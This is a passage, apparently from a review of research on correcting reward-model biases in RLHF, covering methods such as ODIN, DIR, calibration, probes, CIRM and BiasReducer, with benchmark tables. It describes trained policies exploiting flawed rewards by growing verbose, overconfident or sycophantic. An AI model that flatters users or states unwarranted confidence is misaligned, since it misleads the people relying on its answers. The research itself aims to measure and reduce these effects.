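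*ODIN*'s two-output reward model removed almost all of the correlation between reward and length. Because AI judges may favor longer text, *ODIN* compared policies' ratings at the same answer length. The two-output model did better than an ordinary one, even when the ordinary one was combined with a length penalty. A stronger KL penalty also kept answers short, but mostly by keeping the policy close to where it started.

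Correlation detects only straight-line relationships. If a reward rises up to 300 words and falls just as fast afterward, its correlation with length can be zero even though length still matters. Li, Cheng and colleagues' method, DIR, uses mutual information instead:

$$I(X;Y) = E\left[\ln \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}\right]$$

This is zero only if knowing one quantity reveals nothing about the other. DIR can't calculate it directly, so it trains a small classifier that takes the reward model's internal representation of a pair and predicts which answer is longer or has the unwanted feature. The reward model's loss includes a penalty that grows as the classifier does better on the real pairs than on shuffled ones. The two networks train in turn, and the reward model learns a representation from which the feature is hard to recover. If the representation contains no information about the feature,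 the predicted preference can't contain any either.

To test DIR on formatting, the researchers repeated the injection experiment, adding pairs that always favored bold text (0.7% of the data) or lists (1.4%). They compared DIR with removing the biased pairs and with Zhang and colleagues' earlier method, which penalizes correlation between the reward and formatting. The table shows how often each reward model favored the formatted answer.

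| | Ordinary training | Biased pairs removed | Correlation penalty | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 89.0% | 49.0% | 50.5% | 51.2% |
| Lists | 92.5% | 52.5% | 53.0% | 52.0% |

All three corrections brought the preference close to 50%, so this test gives no reason to prefer mutual information to simple correlation. They differed more in general accuracy. Removing the biased pairs lowered accuracy on every part of RewardBench, by four to eight points. A loss that large would be surprising if the filter removed only the injected pairs, so it may have removed useful ones too. DIR raised accuracy by six to nine points on three parts and lowered it by five on the other.

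Natural length bias was much harder to remove. DIR reduced the correlation between reward and length on RM-Bench only from 0.53 to 0.47. Its classifier predicts which answer is longer but not by how much, which may limit how much of the bias DIR can remove. Policies trained with DIR still wrote somewhat shorter answers than the baseline (679 tokens against 754), and an AI judge slightly preferred them.

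### Editing a finished reward model

Retraining a reward model takes a lot of compute, so several methods correct the scores of an existing model instead. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) estimates the average reward of answers of similar length and subtracts it. Suppose a 300-word answer scores 2.0 and a 100-word answer scores 1.5, while typical answers of those lengths score 1.4 and 0.7. The corrected scores are 0.6 and 0.8, so the shorter answer ranks higher. Across 33 reward models, this approach raised RewardBench results by an average of 3.1 points. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a small model to fit a curve between length and reward, so the correction doesn't have to assume the relationship is a straight line.

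Other methods work inside the network. *One Bias After Another* has a language model write short and long correct solutions to the same grade-school math problems, then averages the reward model's internal representations of each group. The difference between the averages gives a direction $p$ that stands for verbosity. For any new answer with representation $h$, the method removes the part that lies along this direction before the model calculates a score:

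$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

This correction, which the researchers call a probe, cut the correlation between length and reward in an older reward model from 0.61 to 0.07 on new prompts. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 across five models fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. A similar probe reduced the penalty for hedging, which is the reward models' own version of the preference for confident wording. Before the correction, adding "I'm not entirely sure" to a right answer lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

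The probe couldn't reduce sycophantic agreement with users' wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems. A single direction is enough only when the model represents the unwanted feature separately from other features.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) presents CIRM, a method that edits the individual neurons whose activity best follows five features: length, number of paragraphs, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. When the model scores an answer, CIRM replaces the activity of those neurons with its median over a set of validation examples, as if every answer were average in these respects. This changes fewer than 2% of the neurons.

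BiasReducer, from Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, changes only the reward model's last layer, a list of weights $w$ that turns the internal representation into a score. It learns to recognize seven attributes, including length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy, partly from natural differences between answers and partly from rewrites that add or remove an attribute. For each attribute it finds the direction $C$ in which the representation tends to move with that attribute, and reduces the weights along it:

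$$w' = w - \lambda\, \frac{w \cdot C}{C \cdot C}\, C$$

With λ = 1, the last layer ignores that direction entirely. The method sets λ to change the scores as much as possible while keeping the loss of accuracy on held-out preference data within a limit. For a new set of answers, it chooses which edits to apply by checking, without using the labels, which attributes influence the scores most. Applying several edits raised average accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons from 52.5% to 60.8% across five reward models.

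### Cases where people chose the shorter, plainer answer

RM-Bench uses rewritten answers and a right answer fixed in advance. Liu, Miao and colleagues used real human choices instead, building Arena-StyleConflict from 140,000 Arena votes. They kept only English conversations with a single exchange, no code and a clear winner. In each of the benchmark's 1,000 pairs, the rejected answer is at least 1.3 times as long as the chosen one and has at least as much formatting.

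| Reward model | Original | Retrained on augmented data | BiasReducer, several edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 20.3% | 27.5% | 56.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 22.9% | 30.2% | 39.7% |
| GRM-8B | 34.1% | 41.2% | 45.2% |
| GRM-3B | 36.2% | 40.3% | 43.6% |
| InternLM2-7B | 50.7% | 48.9% | 69.6% |
| Average | 32.8% | 37.6% | 50.8% |

The original models matched the voter's choice in only a third of these pairs. Careful data curation had not prevented the problem in the small Qwen3 model, which belongs to the recent Skywork-Reward-V2 series.

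The low scores don't measure bias directly, because the benchmark selects pairs by how people voted. Suppose each pair gets one vote, and the voter always has a 60% chance of choosing the longer answer. The benchmark would contain only the 40% of pairs where the voter chose the shorter one. A reward model that always predicted the majority preference would score zero on those pairs, and a rule that always picked the shorter answer would score 100%. An increase from 33% to 51% could reflect better judgment or just a general shift toward short answers. Testing the same edits on pairs where voters chose the longer, more formatted answer would help show which occurred.

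The results are more reassuring when the reward models are used to train policies. Reinforcement learning with the original Mistral reward model increased the average answer of a small Qwen model from 274 words to 331. With the edited reward model, the average was 285 words, and an AI judge rated the answers slightly higher (4.53 out of 10, compared with 4.29). For a small Llama model, training with the edited reward model led to shorter answers of about the same quality. The edits also reduced judged sycophancy in both the Qwen and Llama models.

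### Does the correction remove useful content?

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that earlier corrections made reward models less accurate by ignoring the legitimate influence of length. In the calibration example, the 300-word answer lost because it scored only 0.6 above the average for its length, while the short one scored 0.8 above. Subtracting the average is right if long answers typically score higher because labelers like the look of them, but if they score higher because they answer more of the question, the correction rejected the better answer. *ODIN*'s requirement of zero correlation with length has the same problem, since a good measure of quality should rise with length when longer answers are usually better.

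Some newer reward models overcorrect for length bias. *One Bias After Another* reports that models trained on data curated to remove this bias sometimes chose a concise wrong solution to a math problem over a verbose correct one. Removing the verbosity direction also helped here, because it removes a penalty on length as well as a bonus.

Shinoda and colleagues compared CIRM with a length penalty and with calibration on RM-Bench. The figures are percentages of correct choices.

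| Reward model and correction | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, none | 86.7 | 71.5 | 45.7 |
| GRM, length penalty | 84.0 | 71.6 | 51.3 |
| GRM, calibration | 69.5 | 70.2 | 67.0 |
| GRM, CIRM | 86.2 | 71.9 | 47.6 |
| FsfairX, none | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 |
| FsfairX, length penalty | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 |
| FsfairX, calibration | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 |
| FsfairX, CIRM | 89.0 | 75.7 | 49.0 |

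Accuracy on Easy was high partly because style pointed to the right answer. A reward model that ignored style would do equally well on all three groups, so a successful correction should lower accuracy on Easy toward that on Normal. Calibration nearly achieved this for GRM, but it overcorrected FsfairX, which then favored plain answers about as clearly as some models favor elaborate ones. Shinoda and colleagues count the losses on Easy as a drawback of the older methods. CIRM mostly avoided these losses, but largely by leaving the style bias in place.

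The effect on a trained policy is harder to judge. When a length-penalized GRM chose the training pairs for a Llama model, the model's answers were 28% shorter than with the uncorrected GRM. Its ordinary win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 47.5% to 40.2%, but its win rate after the benchmark's own length correction rose from 37.5% to 44.5%. Which win rate matters more depends on whether the missing text was useful, which neither one measures.

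Bu and colleagues adapt the correction for length instead of applying the same one everywhere, and their experiments showed less unnecessary verbosity and better answers. In a comparison by Li, Cheng and colleagues, a Llama policy trained with this adaptive method averaged 63.9% on nine tests of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 61.4% for a simple length penalty and 62.8% for the baseline. *One Bias After Another* sets a narrower goal than neutrality toward length, which is that length alone shouldn't lead the model to prefer a wrong answer. This works well for math problems, but few open-ended questions have such a clear standard of correctness.

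### Does the bias move to another feature?

Lamparth and colleagues argue that removing one bias can redirect training toward another, an effect they call reward bias substitution. They trained a small Llama model with a penalty on every token it wrote, using four random seeds per setting.

| | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
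| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have called the penalty a success. The proposed explanation is that hedges take up words, so a length penalty discourages them, and reward models already favor confident answers. The loss of accuracy elsewhere may also have come from shorter answers leaving less room to work something out. The same training without the penalty barely changed either measure, so the penalty caused the harm.

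Tests on a fixed set of answers can miss this, as a simple example shows. Suppose half of a model's answers are short, and a length penalty triples the odds of a short answer, raising their share to 75%. The share of confident answers also rises from 50% to 75% if short answers are always confident and long ones always hedged, but it stays at 50% if confidence is unrelated to length. The reward model is identical in both cases, and so are its scores on any benchmark. Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that in some situations, no measurement on a fixed test set can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias or does harm, even if the test includes each answer's true quality.

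Length and sycophancy, for example, were linked in 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. Favoring short answers could therefore also favor sycophantic ones, although the penalty experiment found no significant change in sycophancy.

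Lamparth and colleagues also tested published corrections by using them to choose among many answers to the same prompt. Calibration reduced the average correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04 when they pooled all prompts. Within single prompts, however, four modern reward models now gave shorter answers higher scores, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. The two results differ because some prompts get both longer answers and higher scores, which affects the pooled correlation but not the choice among answers to one prompt. The probe from *One Bias After Another* did better, improving results for four of five reward models.

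The survey found that none of 30 published works on reducing bias had enough evidence to rule out substitution. Five showed a loss of quality in at least one setting. Twelve showed that trained policies improved but didn't track changes in a stated set of other features, and the remaining 13 didn't measure the policy's quality.

The objection rests mainly on one experiment with a small model and a fixed penalty per token, a cruder method than most of those above, so it doesn't establish that corrections usually backfire. When Li, Cheng and colleagues used a smaller penalty per token, trivia accuracy stayed close to the baseline for one model and rose for another, though their reward scales and test conditions differed from those in the first experiment. BiasReducer's policy experiments also tracked sycophancy and overall quality, and both stayed about the same or improved. They didn't report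 confidence or factual accuracy, the measures that worsened in the penalty experiment.

Another option is to correct for several features at once. Li, Cheng and colleagues tried this on data where they had added the phrase "Yes, you are right" to some answers, more often to the preferred ones. Correcting for length alone raised accuracy on Hard comparisons from 39.9% to 44.3%, and correcting for both length and the phrase raised it to 46.9%. But the double correction left a slightly higher correlation with length than correcting for length alone, and it protected less against the phrase than correcting for the phrase alone. Bias toward any feature that isn't corrected for can also still grow.

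Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing each corrected reward model with at least two different starting models, using either best-of-n sampling or a short training run, and recording length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. They prove that this kind of evidence can distinguish the outcomes, but only for the measured features.

### Who decides what counts as a bias?

Most of these methods need a person to name the unwanted feature. CIRM lists five features and BiasReducer lists seven, while the probes need examples with and without the feature. Wang and colleagues' method works from a benchmark, but the benchmark's designers chose which styles to vary. None of these methods would correct for a labeler's preference for varied vocabulary or a reassuring last sentence unless someone thought to look for it.

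Li, Cheng and colleagues also tested InfoRM, an older method that compresses the reward model's whole internal representation in the hope that irrelevant details will drop out. It gave some protection against the added phrase, but policies trained with it did no better than the baseline on the nine tests. Unless the irrelevant features are specified, compression tends to keep any that help predict the labels.

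Identifying the feature does not determine how much of the preference for it to remove. A label looks the same whether or not the labeler would stand by it after a second reading, so any method that uses only the labels will make the same correction in both cases. It may remove a preference that people really have, or keep one they would reject.

To know how much of the reward gap to remove, a developer has to measure how people choose after rereading the answers carefully. If rereading lowered the share choosing bold from 60% to 52%, the reward gap should fall from 0.405 to 0.08, and the developer could set the strength of an edit to match. Reducing the gap to zero would remove too much. The people rereading would have to resemble the original labelers, and the request to reconsider would have to be neutral. Otherwise, the correction would only replace one influence on the choice with another.
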